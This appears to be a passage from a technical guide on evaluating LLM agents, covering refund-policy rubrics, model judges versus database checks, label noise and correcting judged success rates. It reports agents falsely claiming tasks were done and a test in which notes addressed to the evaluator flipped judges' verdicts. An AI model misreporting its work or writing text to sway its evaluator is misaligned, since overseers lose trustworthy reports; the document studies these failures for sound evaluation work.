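"Followed the policy" is too vague to be a criterion. One reader will fail the unconfirmed refund, another will pass it because the customer got what she wanted, and a third will fail almost every run on a technicality. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reprints the shop's full policy, which has enough rules for readers to disagree in this way. It sets out the steps for a return, bans calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, and forbids helping with another customer's account.

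A usable rubric splits the policy into questions and decides the borderline cases in advance:

| Question | The answer is "yes" if | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the agent identify the customer? | Before the return, it found her account by email, or by name and postcode. A user ID alone is not enough. | Script |
| 2. Did it check delivery? | Before the return, it opened the order and the status was "delivered". | Script |
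| 3. Did it list the details? | Before the return, it sent a message naming the item and where the refund would go. | Judge |
| 4. Did the customer agree? | After that message and before the return, she wrote "yes" or an equivalent such as "go ahead". "Thanks" does not count. | Judge |
| 5. Did it do what she agreed to? | The item and payment method in the tool call match those in the message. | Judge |
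| 6. Did it protect other customers? | None of its messages contains details of another person's account or orders. | Judge |
| 7. Did it keep messages and tool calls apart? | No turn contains both. | Script |

The unconfirmed refund gets a "no" on questions 3 and 4. Customers can't agree to details they haven't seen, so both answers come from the same omission, and the shop should count them as one breach rather than penalise the agent twice. Questions 3 to 5 also need a "does not apply" option for customers who change their minds before the return.

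To test the rubric, two people can score the same twenty runs separately and compare their answers. Where they disagree, the rubric probably lacks a rule. Suppose the customer replies, "Yes, but put it on my gift card." One person may count that as agreement and the other may not. The shop could add a rule that any change to the details requires a new message and a new "yes".

Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee the customer got the right refund. For example, the earlier run that returned the glass bottle gets a "yes" on all seven questions.

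### When the judge and the database prefer different agents

The rule behind Question 7 probably helped to reverse a comparison between two agents. Li took public records of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 108 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with four attempts per task. According to the benchmark's database check, Claude succeeded in 71.1% of its attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%. Calculated from unrounded rates, the gap was 9.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 16.0.

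Li then gave the conversations, including the tool calls and their results, to four language-model judges. Three of them also put Claude ahead, by 11.3 to 21.1 points. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1. A shop that relied on this judge would have chosen the agent that made fewer correct refunds, and the result would have looked statistically reliable because the whole interval is above zero.

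This is because the two agents work differently. Claude mixed messages with tool calls an average of 7.4 times per successful shop conversation, compared with 0.5 times for GPT-4o. All of Claude's conversations contained at least one such turn, while 57% of GPT-4o's successful shop conversations had none. The database check doesn't test for the rule, but the judges' instructions included the whole policy and allowed a pass only if the agent had "followed the policy".

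GPT-6 Sol's written reasons support this explanation. Across the shop tasks and a smaller set of airline tasks, it rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in about 111 of them (31.7%). It rejected 236 of GPT-4o's successful conversations without ever citing the rule. Based on the agents' success rates, it rejected roughly 90% of Claude's successes and 68% of GPT-4o's. If the rule was the only objection in those 111 cases, dropping it would cut the rejection rate for Claude's successes to about 61%, below GPT-4o's.

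That calculation gives the largest effect the rule could have had, because the judge may have had other objections in the same cases. Li also looked for an explanation only after seeing the reversal, and a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its verdict. The count of mixed turns is firmer evidence because it comes directly from the conversations. Removing the rule from the judge's copy of the policy and repeating the comparison would test the explanation directly.

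Whether the judge or the database check measured the right thing depends on what the shop wants to know. Li calls this a product decision, which the shop has to make before it tries to correct the judge's errors. If the shop wants to know which agent more often leaves the right refund in the database, the database check is the better guide. GPT-6 Sol judged this poorly. Its Youden index on the shop tasks was only 0.11, so it accepted successful runs barely more often than failed ones. If the shop wants to know which agent obeys every written rule, the judge had good reason to object to Claude, and the database doesn't show whether the rules were followed.

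Most shops would want something between checking the database and judging compliance with the whole policy. Most customers wouldn't mind a message sent alongside a tool call, but they would mind if the agent returned the wrong item or moved their money without asking. A database check misses an unconfirmed refund, while a single verdict on the whole policy can give a harmless message the same weight as that refund. Four judges with the same instructions also differed widely, which is another reason to replace "followed the policy" with separate questions.

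### Combining result and behaviour

The simplest safeguard is to report the two separately and label them clearly. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) wrongly states that an agent on τ-bench receives zero reward if it violates any of the policy's rules. A reader who believed this would take Claude's score of 71.1% as the share of runs without a violation, but every one of its conversations contained a violation.

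A shop choosing an agent eventually needs a rule for combining the results on each criterion. An average is a poor choice because good conduct in one respect can offset a serious breach in another. An agent that gets six "yes" answers out of seven scores 86%, whether it failed to identify the customer or only sent a message alongside a tool call. Weighting the criteria reduces the problem, but an agent can still make up the lost points elsewhere.

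It is better to decide which breaches should fail a run even when its result is correct. A breach should fail the run if it causes harm that the result check cannot detect, or if the agent avoided harm only by luck. Leaking a stranger's address meets the first condition. Skipping the identity check meets the second, and so does the unconfirmed refund, because the agent could not know that the customer agreed with the details. Sending a message alongside a tool call normally meets neither, so the shop can count such turns without failing the run. That would change if, for example, its software lost messages sent this way. Cao and colleagues' rule, under which any violation disqualifies a run, is easier to apply but treats all of these breaches alike.

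Good behaviour should not turn a failed result into a success, since the customer with the wrong bottle still has the wrong refund. But the behaviour scores help find the cause. Given seven "yes" answers on that run, the engineers can look at how the agent picks item numbers and leave the confirmation step alone. Gritta and colleagues recommend a closer look at runs where the result and the compliance score conflict. The agent may have taken a shortcut or found a good route that its designers did not foresee, or the checklist may be wrong.

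The choice of rule can decide which version of an agent wins. Suppose the shop runs an old and a new version 100 times each:

| Runs that meet the standard | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 80 | 75 |
| Correct refund, and the customer agreed first | 68 | 73 |
| Correct refund, the customer agreed first, and no turn mixed a message with a tool call | 60 | 15 |

The old version is better by the first and third standards, and the new version is better by the second. If the shop picks a standard after seeing the table, it can justify either version, so it should write down beforehand which breaches override a correct refund. Under the rule above, it would use the second row and release the new version.

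## Choosing the judge and the evidence it sees

The refund rubric hands three questions to a script and four to a judge. The shop still has to choose that judge and decide what to show it. Counting code, it has four main options:

| Judge | What it can verify | Typical errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Anything the environment records in a known place, such as the amount refunded | Rejects correct work in an unexpected form and misses whatever nobody thought to check | Almost nothing per run, but someone has to write and test it for each task |
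| Language model that reads the trajectory once | Meaning, such as whether "go ahead" counts as a yes | Accepts claims it has no way to check and overlooks details in a long record | One model call per run |
| Language model with tools | The state of the environment, including places the designer did not list | Looks in the wrong place, stops too early or alters what it inspects | Several model calls per run, plus a saved copy of the environment |
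| Human expert | Whether the work is good by the standards of the trade | Gets tired, and may disagree with other experts | Skilled time for every run |

A model judge that only reads can't detect some failures, however it is prompted. For example, if the return tool reports success but the database never records the return, the trajectory looks fine. The three judges in Li's study of programming agents read each patch without running it. For the median agent, they accepted 40%, 66% and 66% of the patches that failed the tests. Some of those tests were wrong, but a judge that could run the code would have had to guess much less.

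A judge with tools could open the customer's order after the run and see that the agent returned the glass bottle, even if nobody had written a check for that. It could also assess a route the designer did not plan for, for example by looking up whether a gift card belongs to the customer. The shop should give it read-only access to a copy of the database saved at the end of the run, because later runs will change the original. Tools don't settle every case, though. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, agents that could run the tests still found fewer broken tasks than engineers did.

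Prices differ widely even among models that only read. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), 1,000 judgments on pairs of written answers cost $0.29 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $13.33 with Claude Opus 5.5. Agent trajectories can be far longer and so cost more to judge. One way to save money is to let a cheap model judge everything and pass its uncertain cases to an expensive one. On a test of instruction following, a small model escalated 17% of cases, and the combination matched Opus's accuracy at about a fifth of the cost. On mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, the small model escalated 41%, and the combination was still three points less accurate than Opus.

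### Model judges and rule-based checks against experts

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared code and model judges with human experts on the same runs. Its 1,302 runs came from web agents, which use a browser to shop, post on forums or update records in office software. The agents ran on four models, and their 351 tasks came from five existing benchmarks. Six web-agent researchers reviewed the screenshots, actions and visible reasoning. For each run, they recorded whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it did anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself.

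Lù and colleagues then tested 12 model judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks against the experts' answers. They measured precision, the share of passed runs that had succeeded, and recall, the share of successful runs that the judge passed (1 minus the false rejection rate). The most precise model judge, GPT-4o with a text description of the final web page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The rule-based checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%.

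Dividing recall by precision gives the number of runs a judge passes for each run that really succeeded. For GPT-4o the ratio is 1.19, so it passes 119 runs for every 100 successes and overstates the success rate. For the rules it is 0.67, so they understate it by a third. The results on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, show the same pattern:

| Model behind the agent | Success rate by experts | By GPT-4o as judge | By rule-based checks |
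|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The errors also change the ranking. Experts scored the GPT-4o agent nine points above the Qwen agent, but both the judge and the rules scored Qwen higher. The judge sometimes scores agents too low, as it did for two of the four agents on one set of harder office tasks.

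Most of the rules' errors are of the kind described earlier for text checks. In one WebArena task, the agent has to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An answer written as a full sentence ending in "Acadia National Park" fails because the rule accepts only the name on its own.

The model judge made different mistakes, and in several of them it accepted the agent's false account of what had happened. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge, which had no screenshot, agreed. Another agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then claimed success, and the judge repeated the claim. The judge also missed parts of the instructions. When a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, the agent only put it in the cart, and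 the judge counted this as a purchase.

More evidence did not reliably help the judge. Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge either a screenshot of the final page, a text description of it, both or neither. Precision was highest with the screenshot alone (64.5%) and slightly lower with both (62.1%). The differences are too small to establish a rule about screenshots, but they are a reason to test each additional input before adopting it.

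### Newer judges that are too strict

Subramanian tested newer models on 292 of the same trajectories, 32% of which were successful, and found the opposite error. The table's last column is recall divided by precision, times 100.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Runs passed per 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 54.3% | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 80 |
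| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 82 |
| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% | 135 |

The first four are ordinary language models that write out a verdict, and all of them understate the success rate. Kev-4B is a small "decision model", which returns a probability for each question and generates no text. Its results look like those of the 2025 judges.

Both results can hold because precision and recall depend both on how well a judge tells good runs from bad ones and on how sure it has to be before it passes a run. AUROC measures only the first, as the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kev-4B scored 0.887 and Haiku 0.874, a difference that could easily be chance. They are about equally good at telling runs apart, but Kev-4B passes a run on much weaker evidence. When Subramanian raised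 Kev-4B's threshold until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its recall fell from 88.0% to 29.3%, so the same model can be too generous or too strict depending on the threshold.

The two tests also used different benchmarks and evidence. Subramanian's set left out two of the five benchmarks. Its judges saw only the first 400 characters of the agent's reasoning at each step and a shortened description of the final page, with no screenshots. Seeing less of the reasoning gave them fewer false claims to accept, but they may also have missed proof of success. Kev-4B saw the same shortened evidence and still passed too many runs, so the evidence alone cannot explain why the others were strict. The comparison still can't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of the evidence they saw.

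The four judges that Li used on τ-bench conversations differed just as much, although they had the same instructions and evidence. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations, while GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of the successful ones. Their Youden indices, averaged over the two agents, were about 0.24 and 0.14, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest at about 0.47.

A designer therefore can't assume that a model judge will be generous or strict. It's better to ask the judge for the probability that a run succeeded, then use a set of runs with trusted labels to choose the threshold for a pass. A shop that wants to find every failed refund should set the threshold high and accept more false alarms. A shop that wants an accurate success rate needs the false passes and false alarms to cancel out, or has to correct the rate for them.

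On the experts' other two questions, the four ordinary models in Subramanian's test spotted repetition well and side effects badly. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 84–90% for repetition and 27–34% for side effects. An agent that clicks the same dead button ten times leaves an obvious trace in the list of actions. To recognise a side effect, the judge has to know what the user wanted left alone, and the change may be on a page it never sees. Only 19 of the runs had side effects, so the lower figures are imprecise, but Lù and colleagues saw the same weakness in GPT-4o mini, where at most 7% of warnings about side effects were right. Code is the better choice for detecting side effects wherever it can compare the environment before and after the run, as the refund check does.

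### Hard queries, rubrics and reference answers

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examines how judges perform as tasks become harder. It uses 3,808 workflows from 15 business fields, such as IT support and contract management, each with one verified sequence of tool calls. Five models proposed their own sequences, and six judges scored each proposal on the tools chosen, their arguments and order, and whether it covered the whole request. A program scored the same four points by comparing each proposal with the verified sequence.

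Without the verified sequence, the judges' agreement with the program on hard queries was between 77% and 82%. A model with 20 billion parameters and the leading commercial models all fell within this range, so a larger judge did not help much. Verma and colleagues call this a structural ceiling and attribute it mainly to the difficulty of the tasks.

Agreement is 100% minus the average gap between the program's score, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the judge's, which can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If the program gives 0.75 and the judge gives 1, that counts as 75% agreement, so the percentage is not the share of correct verdicts. Verma and colleagues also made queries harder by wording them more vaguely while keeping the same verified sequence. The vaguer the request, the more likely it is that a different sequence would also be reasonable. The program's score for order is particularly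 strict because it compares the two sequences position by position, so one harmless extra lookup at the start can put every later call in the wrong place.

Part of the ceiling may therefore come from the reference rather than the judges. The reference probably doesn't explain all of it, because human annotators agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores on a sample of 120 hard cases. The choice of reference also affected which judge came out best. With the verified sequence available, QwQ-32B was closest to the program, but GPT-OSS-120B was closest to the human annotators.

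Of the changes Verma and colleagues tried, a structured rubric made the most difference. Defining what each score means for each of the four points raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points for one combination of judge and agent. The gain was smaller for another combination, and the rubric lowered agreement on hard queries. Asking the judge to reason step by step added at most 0.3 percentage points. A team should therefore work on the rubric first, but test the new version on its own hardest cases before adopting it.

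Showing the judge the verified sequence made agreement fall more slowly as queries became harder, but it lowered overall agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues suspect that these two judges relied too heavily on the sequence and stopped assessing the proposal independently.

Subramanian's results on written answers suggest that a reference helps the judge when a task has one correct result, but can mislead it when many different answers are acceptable. Kev-4B had to pick the best of four answers, with or without a reference answer. On mathematics problems, which usually have one correct result, the reference raised its accuracy from 45% to 80%. On tasks with precise instructions about the form of the answer, which many different texts can satisfy, the reference lowered its accuracy from 45% to 28%. For the refund, the expected final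 database is a good reference, but a recorded sequence of tool calls is a poor one for the same reason that exact matching is a poor criterion.

### The agent's account of its own work

If judges tend to accept what an agent claims, one remedy is to hide the claims from them. Two relevant studies seem at first to conflict.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines "false successes", runs in which the agent tells the customer the job is done but the database shows it isn't. These made up 36% of 1,730 failed runs on the successor to τ-bench. Five model judges had to tell false successes from real ones, under several sets of instructions. The best AUROC was 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, and none of them scored above 0.632.

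Advani's explanation is that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. Three judges rated runs with confident endings as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak support, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure and a sensible judge would also show a gap. Removing the closing message is a better test. It raised the AUROC of four judges, for example from 0.576 to 0.640 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and lowered that of the fifth, but all five remained poor. The most direct evidence comes from a preliminary experiment in which Advani rewrote admissions of failure as confident claims of success, which changed the verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases.

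Advani reports a similar weakness on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone and shopping apps, where the agents write no closing message and the best AUROC was 0.54. That score is little evidence of how good the judges are, because the test set contained only failed runs, half of which the agent had marked as successful. A perfect judge would have called every run incomplete, so its answers would have been the same for both halves.

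Li tested the effect of the agent's final message in a randomised experiment with 21 programming agents and 100 problems, giving 2,100 combinations. For each combination, three judges assessed the agent's patch under three conditions: alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different problem. The unrelated message served as a placebo, to separate the effect of the message's claims from the effect of adding any text.

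The agent's own message changed the acceptance rate of failed patches by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points for the three judges. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero, and the 95% intervals rule out an average increase of more than about 3.5 points for any judge. The placebo had no detectable effect either. One judge seemed to react differently to different agents, but with so many comparisons that may be chance.

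Both findings can be right because the studies differ in design. Li's judges saw the patch, which is the work itself, so a summary added little. Advani's judges saw a conversation and had to find the tool result that contradicted the last message. Advani's rewriting experiment also turned admissions of failure into claims of success, while Li showed judges the agents' original messages. If most of those messages claim success, they don't help a judge tell good patches from bad ones, and a judge may discount them. Li's result does not extend to judges that read whole trajectories. Advani's result does not show that hiding the message would make a judge reliable.

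The safest approach is to choose the evidence separately for each question. To decide whether the refund went through, the judge needs the tool results and a comparison of the database before and after the run, but not the agent's summary. To decide whether the agent listed the details or leaked a stranger's address, the judge has to read the agent's messages, because the question is about them. A single prompt with the whole trajectory and one overall question mixes up these separate questions and their evidence.

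The shop can also repeat Li's experiment on its own runs by judging each run with the agent's closing message, without it, and with the closing message from another run. It would then compare how many failed runs the judge passes in each case. If the three numbers are close, the shop can keep showing the message to the judge.

Agents may also write text aimed at the judge. Subramanian took wrong answers and added a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 0.4–2.3% of the correct verdicts of Haiku 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, but 77.3% of those of Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model. Among 14 decision models, the figure ranged from zero to 49%. The test used written answers, not agent runs, but a team that chooses a small judge to save money should first try the same attack on it.

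Another alternative to a model judge is a simple classifier trained on past runs. One of Advani's classifiers uses only the words and phrases that occur in a trajectory. It takes about a millisecond per run and reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. When Advani moved such classifiers between airline and shop tasks, the AUROC fell to about 0.69 or less, and recovering most of the loss took 50–100 labelled examples of each kind.

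Advani also reports that, with a tenth of runs flagged for review, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found only 13%. This comparison is misleading because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of runs can find at most about 22% of the false successes. The classifier still has the higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on this mix. It would be useful for deciding which runs a person should read, but half of its flags were false alarms when it flagged a tenth of runs. Confident rewording also fooled it about as often as it fooled the judges.

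### Panels of judges

Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each have the shop evaluator's false acceptance rate of 25% and false rejection rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts these rates to about 16% and 3%. If all three always err on the same runs, the vote has the same error rates as a single judge and costs three times as much.

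Li's data on τ-bench show that combining four judges can reduce the error in the measured difference between two agents' success rates. In the shop tasks, GPT-6 Sol's error ran in the opposite direction to the other three judges' errors. A rule that passed a conversation only if at least three of the four judges accepted it reduced the error to 0.5 points in the shop tasks and 2.7 in the airline tasks. The judges split two against two on 27% of conversations, so it mattered how the rule treated ties. When Li counted them as passes, the panel overstated the difference in the shop tasks by 8.3 points.

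On SWE-bench Verified, a majority vote of three judges was less accurate than two of the three judges individually. The vote's average error in comparing two versions of an agent was 4.3 points, while the individual judges had errors of 2.9, 3.3 and 5.1. All three tended to accept failed patches more often when they came from stronger agents, so voting did not remove this shared error. Averaging the judges' probabilities instead of counting votes reduced the error to 3.0 points, about the same as the best single judge.

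The τ-bench result is the less reliable of the two. It rests on only two agents, and Li explored the voting rules after seeing the other results. The measured difference between the agents can also be accurate even when many verdicts are wrong, because the errors can cancel. Before using a panel, a team should test the candidate judges on labelled runs and count how often they misjudge the same ones. Choosing judges from different companies is a reasonable starting point, but the three SWE-bench judges came from two companies and still shared their main error.

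### Judges from the agent's own family

A judge may also favour agents built on its own model or a close relative. Li checked this with the model judges' verdicts from AgentRewardBench, comparing each agent's runs with other agents' runs on the same tasks. One judge based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted Claude's failed runs 5.7 points more often than those of other agents. A Qwen judge accepted Qwen's successful runs 10.8 points more often. But the Llama judge accepted Llama's failed runs 7.9 points less often. The other comparisons were inconclusive. Li made 14 comparisons in all, so a few apparent effects could be due to chance.

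The Claude result is also weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. All 15 of the benchmark's evaluators, including the rule-based checks, accepted Claude's failures more often than other agents', by 5.0 points on average, so the Claude judge's gap of 5.7 points is close to typical. Every evaluator also accepted Llama's failures less often, so the Llama judge was not unusual either. The apparent favouritism and severity may come from something in the agents' runs that affects judges from every family.

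The τ-bench conversations also give mixed evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 was lenient towards Claude's failures and GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o, as self-preference would predict. But GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, favoured Claude, and so did Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the WebArena results above, GPT-4o as a judge ranked the Qwen agent above the GPT-4o agent, contrary to the experts' view.

On this evidence, being from the same model family as the agent is a weak reason to reject a judge that otherwise performs well. A team that suspects favouritism should compare the judge's error rates on the related agent with an unrelated judge's error rates on the same runs. A high acceptance rate alone does not show favouritism, since other judges may be just as lenient with that agent.

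## Measuring the evaluator's errors against trusted labels

Published error rates were measured on other people's agents, and the same judge can perform very differently on another set of runs. A team that wants to rely on its evaluator has to measure the errors on its own runs. This requires reference labels, and producing good ones takes most of the effort.

### Labelling a sample of runs

The shop should draw the runs at random from the agents it is about to judge, including the newest. Any labelled runs it already has from an older agent show how the evaluator handles that agent's mistakes, but the new agent may make different ones.

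A random sample can contain too few failures to measure the false acceptance rate precisely. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, 200 labelled runs will include only about 20 failures. If the evaluator passes 5 of them, its measured false acceptance rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 47%.

The shop can find more failures by labelling a larger share of the runs the evaluator rejected, but it then has to weight the results. In the earlier example of 200 runs, the evaluator passed 128 and rejected 72. If the shop labels all the rejected runs and half of the passed ones, it should find about 60 failures among the rejected runs and 10 among the passed ones. Without weighting, the false acceptance rate appears to be 10/70, or 14%. But each passed run it labels represents two passed runs, so those 10 failures count as 20, and the correct rate is 20/80, or 25%.

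Labellers should not see the evaluator's verdicts, and they should have more evidence than the evaluator does. If the evaluator reads only the conversation, the labellers should also get the order and the database from before and after the run. In AgentRewardBench (Lù et al.), the expert labellers could open the web environment when the screenshots were not enough.

Two people should label some of the runs separately and record their verdicts before discussing them. Discussion improves the labels, but only the earlier verdicts show how often careful people disagree. Labellers also need an "unsure" option. Li left unsure runs out when calculating error rates on AgentRewardBench. That is reasonable, but the same runs are probably hard for judges too, so the shop should report how many it leaves out.

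The evaluator then judges the labelled runs, preferably more than once, with the prompt and settings that the shop will use. Li sent the same patches to three judges twice, and the judges repeated their verdicts in only 88–92% of cases. Such changes largely cancel out in a success rate. When Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) judged the same runs three times in *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark for agents that act on information in images, the success rates of two agents varied by less than two points. But a shop that acts on individual verdicts, for example by reversing a refund, should not rely on a single judgement of a run.

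### How often labellers agree

In AgentRewardBench, a second expert labelled the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena, and the two experts agreed on success or failure in 89.3% of cases. Li counts 84 such runs in the benchmark's test set, which means the experts agreed on 75, and reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.78.

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

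Two people who each pass half of the runs at random will agree about half the time. Kappa corrects for this, so it is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%, so kappa is (0.893 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.78.

The adjustment matters most when nearly all runs have the same correct verdict. Ma and colleagues used a separate judge to decide whether the simulated user in each run had behaved plausibly. The judge agreed with a human labeller on 77 of 100 runs, but kappa was only 0.14. The human had passed 90 of the runs, so a script that passed everything would have agreed 90% of the time. The judge passed 6 of the 10 runs that the human had failed.

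How often people agree on a label also depends on the answer format. *Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, Microsoft, 2026) reports that people agree on 89–93% of pass-or-fail verdicts but only 60–70% of grades on a five-point scale. Teams that need reliable labels should therefore ask yes-or-no questions where they can.

Even with 89% agreement, some labels can still be wrong, and wrong labels distort the measurement most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, and the evaluator has its usual error rates, rejecting 10% of successes and passing 25% of failures. If the labellers mistake 9 successes for failures, they will count 29 failures instead of 20. The evaluator will pass 5 of the real failures and about 8 of the mislabelled successes, so its false acceptance rate will appear to be 45% instead of 25%. The shop should have a second person check every run that the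 evaluator passed and the first labeller failed.

The double labels in AgentRewardBench cover only one agent on one benchmark. The experts may have agreed less often on the harder office tasks.

### The same evidence as the judge, or more

Ma and colleagues instead gave their annotators exactly the information that the judge had, including its instructions, the criteria for completing the task and a list of the database changes. Three annotators each labelled the same 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent set-ups, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The majority verdict became the reference label. On average, two annotators agreed on 89.3% of runs, with a kappa of 0.78, by coincidence the same figures as in AgentRewardBench.

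When annotators see the same evidence as the judge, their labels show how well the judge uses that evidence. If the judge disagrees with them, the reason can't be that it had less information. But if the evidence omits something important, the annotators will miss it too, and the judge will look better than it is. Labels made with more evidence are a better test of whether the verdicts are right, but they don't show whether a wrong verdict came from poor judgment or missing information.

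A shop can separate the two causes by using both designs on a small sample. One person labels the runs from the conversation alone, and another labels the same runs with the database as well. If the judge and the person who read only the conversation both wrongly pass a refund for the glass bottle, the judge needs better evidence. If that person spots the error, the shop needs better instructions for the judge or a better judge. Neither design reveals mistakes that the judge and all the labellers make.

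### Why agreement is not enough

Ma and colleagues compared four judges with the majority label. The annotators passed 44 of the 100 runs.

| Judge | Agreement | False acceptance | False rejection | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 17.9% | 6.8% | 51 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 3.6% | 27.3% | 34 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 16.1% | 15.9% | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 3.6% | 40.9% | 28 |

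Qwen and Claude agreed with the annotators almost equally often but made opposite mistakes. Claude passed only 2 of the 56 failed runs, so its passes are trustworthy, but it rejected more than a quarter of the successful runs. Qwen passed nearly all the successful runs, but also about one in six of the failed ones. Ma and colleagues chose Claude because they preferred to understate success.

They also describe Claude's kappa of 0.71 as close to the ceiling, which they take to be the 0.78 between annotators. This overstates how close Claude is, because Claude is scored against the majority of three annotators, which is more reliable than any one of them. If the annotators' errors were independent, their 89.3% agreement would mean that each was wrong on about 6% of runs and the majority on about 1%. A fourth annotator of the same quality would then agree with the majority on 93–94% of runs,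 compared with Claude's 86%. The annotators' errors probably overlap, since they all saw the same evidence, so the gap between Claude and a fourth annotator may be smaller.

Agreement can also rise while one of the two error rates gets much worse. kaiqi describes a revised evaluator that checks whether an agent understood and met the user's request. Its agreement with human experts rose from 66.0% to 75.7%, but its recall fell from 83.3% to 62.2%, so it wrongly rejected more than twice as many good responses. The published figures imply that the share of bad responses it accepted fell from about half to under a tenth. The revision is probably better overall, as kaiqi concludes, but not for a team that mainly wants to avoid rejecting good work.

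A team should publish how many good and bad runs the evaluator passed and how many of each it rejected. Readers can calculate agreement, kappa, the Youden index and both error rates from these four counts, but they can't recover the counts from an agreement figure.

### Correcting a judged success rate

Suppose the shop next judges 5,000 runs that nobody has labelled. If the two error rates still hold, it can recover the true success rate by solving the earlier formula. With x for the true success rate, a for the acceptance rate on successes and f for the false acceptance rate, that formula is

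judged rate = a × x + f × (1 − x) = f + (a − f) × x

Since a − f is the Youden index J, solving for x gives

true rate = (judged rate − f) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for model judges. In the example of 200 runs, the evaluator passed 64%, so the true rate is (0.64 − 0.25) / 0.65, or 0.60, the same rate the reviewers found.

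Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the judged rate. A one-point error becomes about 1.5 points with the shop's J of 0.65, and about 9 points with GPT-6 Sol's J of 0.11 on the τ-bench shop tasks. The error rates are estimates too, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that accounts for this. With a weak judge, the interval is too wide for the correction to be much use, and the corrected rate can fall below 0% or above 100%.

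Ma and colleagues had several judges score the same agent, which allows a simple check. The Claude judge gave Claude 4.5 Opus a success rate of 48.8%, Gemini gave it 53.5% and Qwen gave it 58.5%. Applying each judge's error rates from the 100 labelled runs gives corrected rates of about 65%, 55% and 54%. The corrected rates should be the same, because the agent has only one true success rate.

The small sample may explain the difference. The Claude judge wrongly rejected 12 of 44 successful runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 16% to 42% for its false rejection rate. The judge's error rates on Opus may also differ from its average over the five set-ups. A team with two judges can run the same check, and if the corrected rates are far apart, it should not publish either.

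### When the agent changes

The correction is riskiest when a team applies error rates measured on an old version of its agent to a new version. This is also when the correction is most appealing, because reusing the old rates is cheaper than labelling more runs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* justifies this reuse if the evaluator's verdicts depend only on whether a run succeeded, and not on which agent produced it.

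Suppose the new version succeeds 70% of the time. Its failures are more convincing, so the evaluator now accepts 40% of them, while the false rejection rate stays at 10%.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 70% |
| False acceptance rate | 25% | 40% |
| Judged success rate | 64% | 75% |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 60% | 76.9% |

The true gain is 10 points and the judged gain is 11. The correction raises the estimate to 16.9 points, so the shop would have done better to use the uncorrected judged rates.

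Li gives a general formula for this error. It starts with the amount by which the changed error rates raise the new version's judged rate:

δ = (change in acceptance rate on successes) × x + (change in false acceptance rate) × (1 − x)

Here x is the new version's true success rate, so δ = 0 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 points. The old correction divides δ by the old version's Youden index, so the corrected rate is too high by 0.045 / 0.65, or 6.9 points.

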